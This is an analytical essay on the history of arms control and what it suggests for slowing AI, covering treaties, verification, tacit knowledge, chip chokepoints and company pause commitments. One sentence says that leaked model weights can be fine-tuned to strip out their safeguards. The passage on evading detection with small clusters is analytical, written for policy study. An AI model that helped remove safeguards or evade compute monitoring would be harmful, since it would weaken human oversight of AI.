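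The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, though Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used such weapons first. In the Second World War the major powers had large stocks of gas but hardly used it in battle, even while they were bombing one another's cities. Scharre and Lamberth think the treaty helped but that experience mattered more. Germany had hoped in 1915 that gas would break the stalemate, but by 1939 generals knew that it would bring retaliation in kind and probably not change the result. The restraint failed where the victims could not retaliate. Japan used gas against China, which had none, and Nazi Germany used it to murder prisoners in the Holocaust.

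Later treaties also prohibited making or keeping such weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. When the Soviet Union signed, it was building a second generation of its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and continued in secret into the 1990s. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme who defected in 1992, later wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

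The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials thought its nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. It therefore gave up little by joining the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention gave it no way to find out what the Soviet Union was doing or to show Soviet officials that it had ended its own program.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them while international inspectors watch. By 2022 members had destroyed 99% of what they had declared, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stock in July 2023. Such checks are unusual. Apart from nuclear agreements, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major arms treaties since the Second World War that require verification, and one of them, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe,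 has been abandoned.

The stockpiles a country declares may not include all its chemical weapons. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but Bashar al-Assad's forces used chemical weapons again afterwards, often against civilians who had no masks. Even so, nobody has uncovered a breach of the chemical convention as large as the Soviet breach of the biological one. Inspections are probably part of the reason, but members also signed the chemical convention after the Cold War, when the two largest owners had less reason to keep their stocks.

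### Why governments refuse inspectors

Governments do not insist on inspectors in every arms treaty, which may seem odd after the Soviet case. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this with a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to defeat the country that allows them.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If both care about the future almost as much as the present, the first state will keep a deal when

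[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, *G* is what the cheating state would gain from success, and *k* is the programme's cost, so the right-hand side is the average profit from cheating. *S* is the value that the two sides save by having a deal. The watching state could offer all of it as a reward for compliance. The cheating state loses the reward if its programme succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if monitors detect the programme first, which they do with probability τ.

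Suppose a programme costs 1 unit, has a 20% chance of success and would gain the cheat 20 units if it succeeded. Cheating is then worth 3 units on average. If the deal saves the cheat 5 units, the chance of losing them must be at least 60% to deter cheating. A successful programme would also end the deal, so monitors must catch half of the programmes that have not yet succeeded. If success were worth only 15 units, catching a quarter would be enough.

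Inspections that catch cheating can also reveal where a country is weak. Coe and Vaynman show that without this second effect, enough inspection would make a deal possible in their model, however tempting it was to cheat. But beyond some level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by using what it has learned to attack or to build its own weapons than by keeping the deal. If it needs to catch 50% of secret programmes, but any access that lets it catch more than 40% would make an attack worthwhile, no treaty is possible, even though both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

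Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors. The Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons, also guarded Saddam, and the palaces where he lived were plausible hiding places for weapons. He had reason to fear the inspectors, because the CIA had infiltrated their teams while the United States was trying to organise his overthrow. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

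Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies could count the hulls. A factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so a limit on aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because it did not want France to see how little it had in its stores, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

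Better methods of inspection can ease the conflict. American and Soviet talks about freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but the two countries reached a similar agreement in 1972, by which time they could count each other's missile silos by satellite without permission. Mobile missiles were harder to count. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of any Soviet missile site at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 relied on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty.

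The three rivalries that Coe and Vaynman examine account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The problem therefore arose in important places, though the figure doesn't show that it caused the spending. Politics also mattered, as the Soviet Union dropped its objections to inspections under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Vaynman argues in a later book that the uncertainty such changes create can make agreements possible, according to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*.

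The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) offers a simpler explanation. It argues that hostile governments will not limit weapons they think are critical to their aims, and that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Soviet biological programme fits this view well. The INF Treaty is a weaker fit because the Soviet Union destroyed more missiles than the United States did, although Russia later broke the treaty and the United States left in 2019.

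### Mines on the Russian border

Governments first tried to control anti-personnel mines in 1980 with rules on where armies could lay them. Many armies ignored the rules, and by the mid-1990s there were more than 110 million mines in 68 countries. Campaigners then pressed for a complete ban. Only 14 governments supported one in 1995, but 122 signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. Members may not use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. By 2022 states had destroyed more than 53 million mines without formal inspections. The United States, Russia and China had never joined the treaty.

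Finland and Poland joined the Mine Ban Treaty late. Finland finished destroying its million mines in 2015, and Poland destroyed more than a million in 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European states withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines there on an enormous scale. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the treaty. The speaker of Lithuania's parliament said the enemy "is not bound by any conventions", according to TRT World's *Poland, Baltics signal intent to withdraw from landmines treaty*. Those four countries and Finland gave formal notice that summer. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so all five had left by the end of February 2026, with Poland the last to leave. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this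 the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

The first practical steps followed in the autumn. In *Finland’s plan to acquire one million landmines*, Overton (2026) criticises a Finnish plan to buy about as many mines as the country had destroyed. Estonia lifted its ban on transporting mines across its territory (Ukrinform, *В Естонії скасували заборону на перевезення протипіхотних мін*, 2026), though its defence minister had said in 2025 that the country had no plans to use any.

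The case is close to an experiment on competitive pressure. These countries joined between 2003 and 2012, when a Russian attack seemed unlikely, and left after Russia had attacked a neighbour with the weapon they had given up. Of the six NATO members that share a land border with Russia, five have left and Norway has stayed, so the pressure was strong but not enough by itself to make every country leave. Scharre and Lamberth anticipated the problem in 2022, writing that countries might wonder whether the goodwill gained by signing was worth losing a weapon that could defend their borders.

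Ukraine remains a member of the treaty but uses mines, and says it has suspended the treaty while it fights. Landmine Monitor (2025), which campaigners publish to track compliance, calls that unlawful. The United States gave Ukraine mines in 2024, ending a 32-year moratorium on exporting them, according to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense*. The Monitor's next report found that Ukraine was also making new kinds, including 3D-printed mines dropped by drones, according to a summary in Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d’interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people worldwide in 2025, and 84% of the victims whose status was known were civilians.

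The mine ban treaty still has about 162 members, and Lebanon joined in 2026 despite an ongoing conflict. But most members do not expect to be invaded, so their continued membership is weak evidence of what they would do if they faced that threat. The ban on stockpiles has made it slower and more expensive to return to using mines, since Finland must now buy new ones to replace those it once stockpiled.

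### A ban on lasers before anyone used them

In the early 1990s engineers were close to making battlefield lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. In 1995 governments agreed to ban them before any army had used one in war. Many countries could build such a laser, and it would have some military value, but no army has fielded one.

The drafters limited the ban on blinding lasers to those "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. They set no limit on power or wavelength, so better technology has not made the ban obsolete. Armies may still use lasers to find targets or to dazzle an enemy temporarily, which serves much of the same purpose. The ban is good evidence that governments can agree on a rule before a weapon is in use, but weak evidence that they could do so for a weapon with no substitute.

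Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that early bans have an advantage, because armies do not yet depend on the weapon for defence. The disadvantage is that nobody knows how the weapon will develop. In 1899, for example, diplomats prohibited gas in shells but did not think of canisters.

### What separates success from failure

Scharre and Lamberth group the reasons bans succeed under two headings. *Desirability* is how much governments want a ban, which depends mainly on how useful they think the weapon is and how horrible or destabilising it seems. *Feasibility* is whether they can make the ban work, which is easier if the rule is clear, armies can obey it, each side can see whether the others are complying, and few countries need to agree.

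They apply these ideas to 44 attempts at control, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Counting their verdicts gives these totals.

| Verdict | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Successful, or largely so | 26 |
| Successful for a time, then lapsed or collapsed | 6 |
| Mixed or partial success | 3 |
| Failed | 6 |
| Unknown | 3 |

Unlike Maas's collection of technologies that people held back, the table includes failures, so it can be used to calculate a rough success rate. Of the 41 attempts with a known result, 26 succeeded, or 63%. That is surprisingly high, but it counts only attempts, and governments seldom try to control a weapon they value. Scharre and Lamberth call arms control the exception rather than the rule. At least six of the successes concern things that no army relied on, such as weapons on the Moon or nuclear weapons on the seabed.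 Another counted success is Japan's restriction of firearms, where they follow Perrin's account and overstate how completely Japan gave up the gun. Their verdicts date from 2022, before five countries left the mine ban and New START expired.

Four of the six failures were rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances and prohibited it in others: gas in shells, the bombing of undefended cities, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the 1980 rules on mines. The rules required a submarine to surface and warn a merchant ship, which made the submarine an easy target even for a lightly armed ship. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. A complete ban leaves less room for such accidents and for legal arguments, such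 as whether a rule against gas in shells also covers gas released from canisters.

Three of the six temporary successes collapsed after the Cold War, when agreements between two blocs no longer covered every country that mattered. The United States left a treaty limiting missile defences because it was worried about North Korea and Iran, which the treaty did not bind. Russia complained that the INF Treaty left China free to build the missiles Russia had given up.

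Fear of retaliation seems to matter more than legal form. Several informal understandings have lasted, while countries at war have broken formal treaties. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. When one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did too, and Morrow concluded that "Unilateral restraint is rare." Retaliation works like the punishment for defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The threat of retaliation protects only those who can carry it out, which helps to explain why governments have mostly used gas against people who had no gas themselves.

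### Did states give up only what they didn't need?

Sceptics of arms control say that governments ban weapons they have little use for and keep the ones that win wars. Lamberth and Scharre largely agree, and the comparison between gas and nuclear weapons supports them. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the nine states that have them consider them too valuable to give up. The Church banned the crossbow in the twelfth century, but armies were soon using it widely.

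The objection does not hold as a general rule, though, because states have also given up useful weapons. Gas has real military value, if only because it forces soldiers to wear masks, which make them see poorly, tire quickly and shoot badly. Mines were useful enough that Finland wanted a million of them back. Most important, countries such as Germany and Japan have gone without nuclear weapons, even though the value of those weapons is clear.

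Governments also change their minds about how useful a weapon is. In 1915 Germany thought gas might win the war, but by 1939 hardly anyone expected it to decide a war. Finland judged in 2012 that it could do without mines, then reversed that judgment in 2025. A ban can therefore hold for decades and then fail because the threat has changed, even if the weapon is the same.

The evidence is consistent with a narrower version of the objection, that no great power has permanently given up a weapon it believed to be decisive and could not replace. Governments that have given up a useful weapon could usually do much of the same job another way, or they expected their rivals to retaliate with the same weapon.

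| Weapon | Main treaty | Inspections | Substitute | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 | Yes, of civilian plants in states without the bomb | A nuclear-armed ally, for some countries | Nine states have them; New START has expired |
| Biological | 1972 convention | None | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | Ban in force, after a huge Soviet breach |
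| Chemical | 1993 convention | Yes | Explosives | Declared stocks destroyed; some later use, notably in Syria |
| Anti-personnel mines | 1997 treaty | None, but members report on their stocks | Anti-vehicle mines and artillery, in part | About 162 members; five states near Russia have left |
| Blinding lasers | 1995 protocol | None | Lasers that dazzle temporarily | No army has fielded them |

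## Whether knowledge can be contained once it exists

Destroying a weapon does not destroy the knowledge of how to make another. Sceptics of disarmament therefore say that nobody can uninvent the bomb, and opponents of AI regulation say much the same about AI. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi called the belief about the bomb "largely wrong".

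### Skills that nobody can write down

"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995) accepts that textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, but argues that building a bomb also takes tacit knowledge. People learn this kind of skill by practice and from one another, and written documents do not fully convey it. For example, most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it. If weapons designers retired without training successors, their skill would be lost, and anyone who wanted it back would have to relearn it by trial and error.

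The physicists who planned the Los Alamos laboratory underestimated how much work an atomic bomb would take. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six people could solve the theoretical problems of designing one. Within three years of opening, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. In *Knowing Machines*, which includes a longer version of the argument he wrote with Spinardi, MacKenzie explains that most of the unexpected work was engineering. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943, but nobody had needed to shape explosives so precisely or work with plutonium before.

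Designers the pair interviewed decades later still relied on judgement. Their computer programs ran to as many as a million lines, yet they considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's yield was within 25% of it. A new designer took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. In the late 1980s the United States had only about 50 to 70 good designers. One of them had tried to write everything down in a secret textbook and given up.

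Other countries also had to redo work that the Americans had already done. The Soviet team had a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and set out to copy it. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and was questioned about why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later said that his scientists had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, but their bomb still took longer to build than the American one and differed from it. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistani engineers then took several years to master.

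| Country | Start of programme | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to a hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 3 |

These dates are weaker evidence than they look. Each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken, and the time depended partly on how urgently each government pursued the work and how many resources it provided. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit this, and also that many of the designers they interviewed wanted to keep testing weapons and so had a motive to stress how much their work depended on experience, though colleagues who favoured a test ban did not deny that it did. The first test in every later country also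 seems to have worked, which suggests that a capable team can recover the missing skill.

Iraq is a better test of whether money can replace experience. From the 1970s it bought furnaces, presses, cameras and weapons-related software from Western companies, and its scientists searched the published literature thoroughly. By 1991 they had at least five designs, all primitive, and had not settled on one. MacKenzie cites a judgement that the programme's greatest weakness was its lack of skilled people. But Iraq wanted a warhead small enough for a missile. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, once argued that a small group with stolen material could make a cruder bomb with ordinary tools, though as far as anyone knows, nobody has tried. He later signed a more cautious analysis, which said the group would need specialists in several fields.

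### Fogbank

The United States has lost and recovered one of these skills. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s, then closed and dismantled the factory. In 2000 it began a programme to refurbish the warheads, which required more Fogbank. According to the GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, the government had kept few records of the manufacturing process, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left.

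It built a new factory, but in 2007 the Fogbank still came out wrong. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* gives one reason, citing a Los Alamos journal. The new process made purer Fogbank than the old one, but the warhead depended on an impurity in the original material. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop a substitute.

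The agency responsible for the warheads denied that it had ever lost the recipe and said that the new material was at least as good as the old, in a reply that appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). It conceded that losing experienced staff had made the work harder. Poor management also played a part, since the GAO found that the new factory opened about a year late, almost exactly the length of the warhead's delay.

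Whichever account is right, the government did eventually remake a material it had produced routinely in the 1980s, but it took until 2008, despite having a working pilot plant, old warheads to examine and plenty of money.

### How hard it is to learn again

People who doubt that disarmament could last reply that relearning is easier than discovery. Marginal Revolution's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who expected disarmed states to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild their weapons. Every crisis would then become a nuclear crisis, because whoever rebuilt first could coerce the rest. Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, doubted that rebuilding would go as planned. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back* includes his warning that weapons design can be "terribly hard to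 re-learn after a long absence".

MacKenzie and Spinardi accept part of the reply. Anyone who starts again knows the task is possible, which helps them persist through early failures and persuade a government to pay. The Soviet Union moved from a modest project to an all-out effort only after Hiroshima. Later teams also knew which approaches had worked, so they could concentrate on one of them. Four countries followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them did it faster than the United States had. Some of the relevant skill would also survive in the nuclear power industry and in companies that work with explosives, even if every weapons laboratory closed.

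Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the question as a matter of degree. A country that has dismantled its warheads but kept the parts could rebuild them quickly. One that has also closed its factories and let its experts disperse would need much longer, and one without nuclear power would need even longer. Ritchie thinks a determined enough state could probably build the weapons in any of these cases.

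Uninvention in the strict sense therefore looks impossible, but slow relearning can still give other countries time to act. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction. If a country needs five years to rebuild a weapon and its neighbours would notice within two, the neighbours have three years to respond. If it needs only three months, it may finish before they notice.

They also predicted that the nuclear powers might lose the skill by accident once testing stopped. During a moratorium that began in 1958, American designers increasingly trusted their computer programs. Later tests showed that the programs had badly underestimated how ageing affected many weapons. The larger loss they feared has not yet happened. The United States has tested no weapon since 1992, but it has kept its laboratories busy, and its planned new warhead, the W93, draws on designs it tested before then.

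### Knowledge that fits in a file

Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a passage in which MacKenzie and Spinardi define explicit knowledge as instructions that people can put into "words or symbols" and so copy without meeting. Encryption software is almost entirely explicit knowledge.

In the early 1990s, American law classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence to export it, and in practice they could sell most foreign customers only products with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the work. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations.

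The US government restricted exports of strong encryption but could not stop it from leaving the country. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Customs officials investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The export rules did not cover printed books, so supporters published the program's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into computers. Mathematicians in other countries understood the methods anyway, and foreign companies sold products that American ones could not. In January 2000 the government lifted most of the export controls on retail encryption software.

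The controls failed to contain the knowledge, but they did delay its use. For years many people abroad had browsers with weak encryption because American companies shipped them that way. Some of the weakness outlasted the law, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the short keys of the 1990s.

A description of the bomb was harder to use than a copy of PGP. Khariton's team still had to build an industry after receiving the description, while someone who downloaded PGP had the finished program and needed only an ordinary computer to run it.

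### Chokepoints

Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons mainly by controlling the materials needed to make them, enriched uranium or plutonium. These materials are a chokepoint, which is a scarce material, machine or supplier that anyone building a technology needs. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up less than 1% of natural uranium but typically about 90% of the uranium used in weapons. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so a country has to make it in a reactor and then separate it chemically. Enriching uranium and producing plutonium both require large industrial plants. Construction of the American plutonium reactors at Hanford employed 45,000 people at its peak.

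The materials needed for a nuclear bomb are unusually well suited to regulation. Every bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, few organisations can produce them, and the plants are hard to hide. *Can a technology really be stopped?* points out that private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the energy would be. Inspectors can also measure the material, and they have a definite quantity to look for because the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that a bomb cannot be ruled out.

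Even so, the chokepoint has weaknesses. A country that enriches uranium to the 3 to 5% or so used in power stations has already done well over half of the work needed to reach weapons-grade, about 90%. Centrifuge technology can also spread. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

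### Preventing an invention or preventing its spread

Heninger, who wrote AI Impacts' case studies, argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread. Innovation in an industry usually happens in a few places that took a long time to develop, and if regulators suppress it there, it often does not move elsewhere. Once somebody has succeeded, other countries can see the benefits and copy the design.

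Hiroshima's effect on Soviet policy supports the second half of this claim. Britain's 1952 test similarly convinced French officials that a country smaller than a superpower could build a bomb. But the nuclear record as a whole suggests the opposite, since nobody prevented the invention and only nine states have the weapon 81 years later. Preventing an invention also requires governments to act before anyone can show them the danger, while those trying to stop its spread know what to look for.

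Whether Heninger's claim holds seems to depend on how easily a technology can be copied. It holds for encryption, which took no effort to copy, so one release was enough to spread it. It is doubtful for the atomic bomb, because everyone who copied it needed years of work and a supply of controlled material. AI resembles the bomb while a company is training a model, but afterwards the model is easy to copy, like encryption.

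### The supply chain for AI chips

Training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips. Carlsmith thinks the chips' very specific supply chain gives governments significant leverage over AI. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips, though Google, AMD and Huawei also design their own. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced ones outside China. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make almost all the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

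The narrowest point in chipmaking is a machine that prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. It fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and extremely smooth mirrors direct the light onto the silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, for well over $100 million each, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. The machines are hard to copy because building them takes tacit knowledge, but people can take that knowledge with them when they leave. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

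A government can see much of this system. There are few advanced chip factories, and each costs tens of billions of dollars. Large data centres are also easy to spot. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, and satellites can photograph the buildings and power lines.

Under export controls, regulators lose track of a chip once a customer has it. Smugglers have sent restricted chips to China through companies in other countries, and developers can rent chips abroad without importing any. Customs officers also cannot tell what a chip will be used for, because the same hardware can train a new model, answer questions with an old one or forecast the weather. Small clusters are very hard to detect. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, and that many use about as much power as four or five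 electric kettles.

Yudkowsky and Soares want manufacturers to build a remote off switch into AI chips and regulators to be able to shut down any large data centre in an emergency, as operators can with a nuclear reactor. They concede in *Can a technology really be stopped?* that these measures would not be enough, since there may be no warning before a disaster. The measures would also do nothing about the millions of chips already sold without a switch.

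### Published methods and released models

Much of the knowledge behind AI is public. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models, and no government could now make it secret again. Leading companies have since become more secretive, but their employees change jobs and other researchers rediscover their methods.

Training a large model still takes some tacit knowledge. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced engineers to restart training manually at least 35 times in about two months. Meta published the engineers' logbook, so some of what they learned is now in writing for anyone to read. If a pause dispersed such teams, some of their skill would probably be lost, as happened when the Fogbank factory closed, but the logbooks and code would remain.

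Using a finished model takes far less skill than building one. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are stored as a file that can be copied. The weights of DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model mentioned earlier, take up about 700 gigabytes, which a fast home connection can download in an hour and a half. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly online. Anyone with a copy can also train the model further, including to remove its safeguards, at a small fraction of the original cost.

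Once a developer has released a model's weights, a government cannot get the model back, though it can limit who runs it on a large scale, because that takes many chips. To keep a dangerous model from spreading, the government has to prevent the weights from being released or stolen, or stop the training run that would produce them. Restricting access to chips works best at the training stage.

### How falling costs erode a limit

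The chokepoint weakens as training gets cheaper. Suppose a training run costs *C* today, inspectors would miss any project that spends less than *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year. After *t* years the run costs *C*/*r*ᵗ. It drops to *B* when

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*r*)

Carlsmith uses an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which means it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Better chips have also increased the computing power that a dollar buys by very roughly a third a year. Multiplying the two factors gives an *r* of about 3.8. If a run costs $100 million and inspectors would miss one that costs $1 million, anyone with $1 million can repeat the run in secret after about three and a half years.

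The eight-month figure is uncertain. Researchers at Epoch AI, who estimated it in 2024, gave a range of 5 to 14 months, which would put the answer between about 2.4 and 5.2 years. The estimate also dates from before AI systems did much of the research themselves, so the cost may be falling faster now.

Epoch AI's more recent *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That figure should not be put into the formula, where it would cut the time to 1.8 years, because it measures the price of using models to answer questions, not of training them. Using a model gets cheaper partly because companies train small models on the answers of large ones, and a secret project may have no large model to learn from.

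Stricter inspection gains little time because the formula is logarithmic. Detecting projects one-tenth the size would add only about 1.7 years. Slowing the fall in cost can add much more time.

| What keeps improving | *r* | Years until $1 million buys a $100 million run |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and chips | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Training methods only | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Chips only | 1.3 | 16 |

Halting progress in chips, which depends on a few factories, would therefore add less than a year, while halting progress in training methods would add more than twelve years. But those methods are mostly text and code, which governments have found much harder to control. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as hardware. Chip controls may help restrict both, because researchers need a lot of computing power to test which new methods work at large scale.

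For superintelligence, nobody knows *C*. If the first one would cost $100 billion to train with today's methods and chips, then at the same *r* a $1 million project could afford it in almost nine years. But that project would also have to work out how to build something nobody had built before, without knowing it was possible.

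## Whether competition defeats the regulation of AI

Governments could slow AI by restricting chips and data centres, but people who think competition defeats regulation predict that they won't be willing to. They expect companies to press on for fear of falling behind one another, and governments to leave them free to do so for fear of falling behind other countries. By December 2026, this prediction could be compared with what companies and governments had done.

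### What companies promised

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, signed it. The institute's *Statement* (2026) says the letter "was not heeded". According to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, it had no effect on the industry's pace. Google was training its Gemini model that May, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, in July.

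The letter called for a voluntary pause, and some of the people it addressed saw no need for one. Amodei did not think slowing down made much sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to act coherently on their own, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. But he also cited rivalry, telling the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values" (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

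In September 2023, Anthropic made a more specific promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. The promise did not depend on what other companies did. Anthropic dropped it on 24 February 2026.

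The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the company's reasons. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before competition had tested it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

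In a post explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons too. It had trouble telling whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A company that cannot tell whether it has crossed its own threshold would struggle to keep such a promise even without competitors. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone, since a RAND report had called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible", and it blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate".

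Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or if every competitor with a comparable model can make a strong case that its model is safe. In the second case, Anthropic will delay until it can do the same. Neither condition covers a close race against careless rivals, where the original promise would have mattered most.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that the company would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. They think a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less, because it would mainly change who was in front. If the company means what it says, it is behaving like a player in a stag hunt. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and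 faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further.

Companies have kept some other restraints and dropped others. Anthropic introduced its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons in May 2025 without waiting for anyone else, and says the cost was reasonable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models but reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept some limits on military use and was still fighting the White House over them in court in November, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Keeping those limits was expensive, so companies do not give up every costly restraint.

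### Calls to slow down together

In 2026, more people in the AI industry began asking for a way to slow down together. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because every company and country was under intense pressure not to do so alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

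Amodei went further on 12 September, writing that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not propose to stop training models. Earlier that month, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws had asked the companies to agree on a common framework for pacing development.

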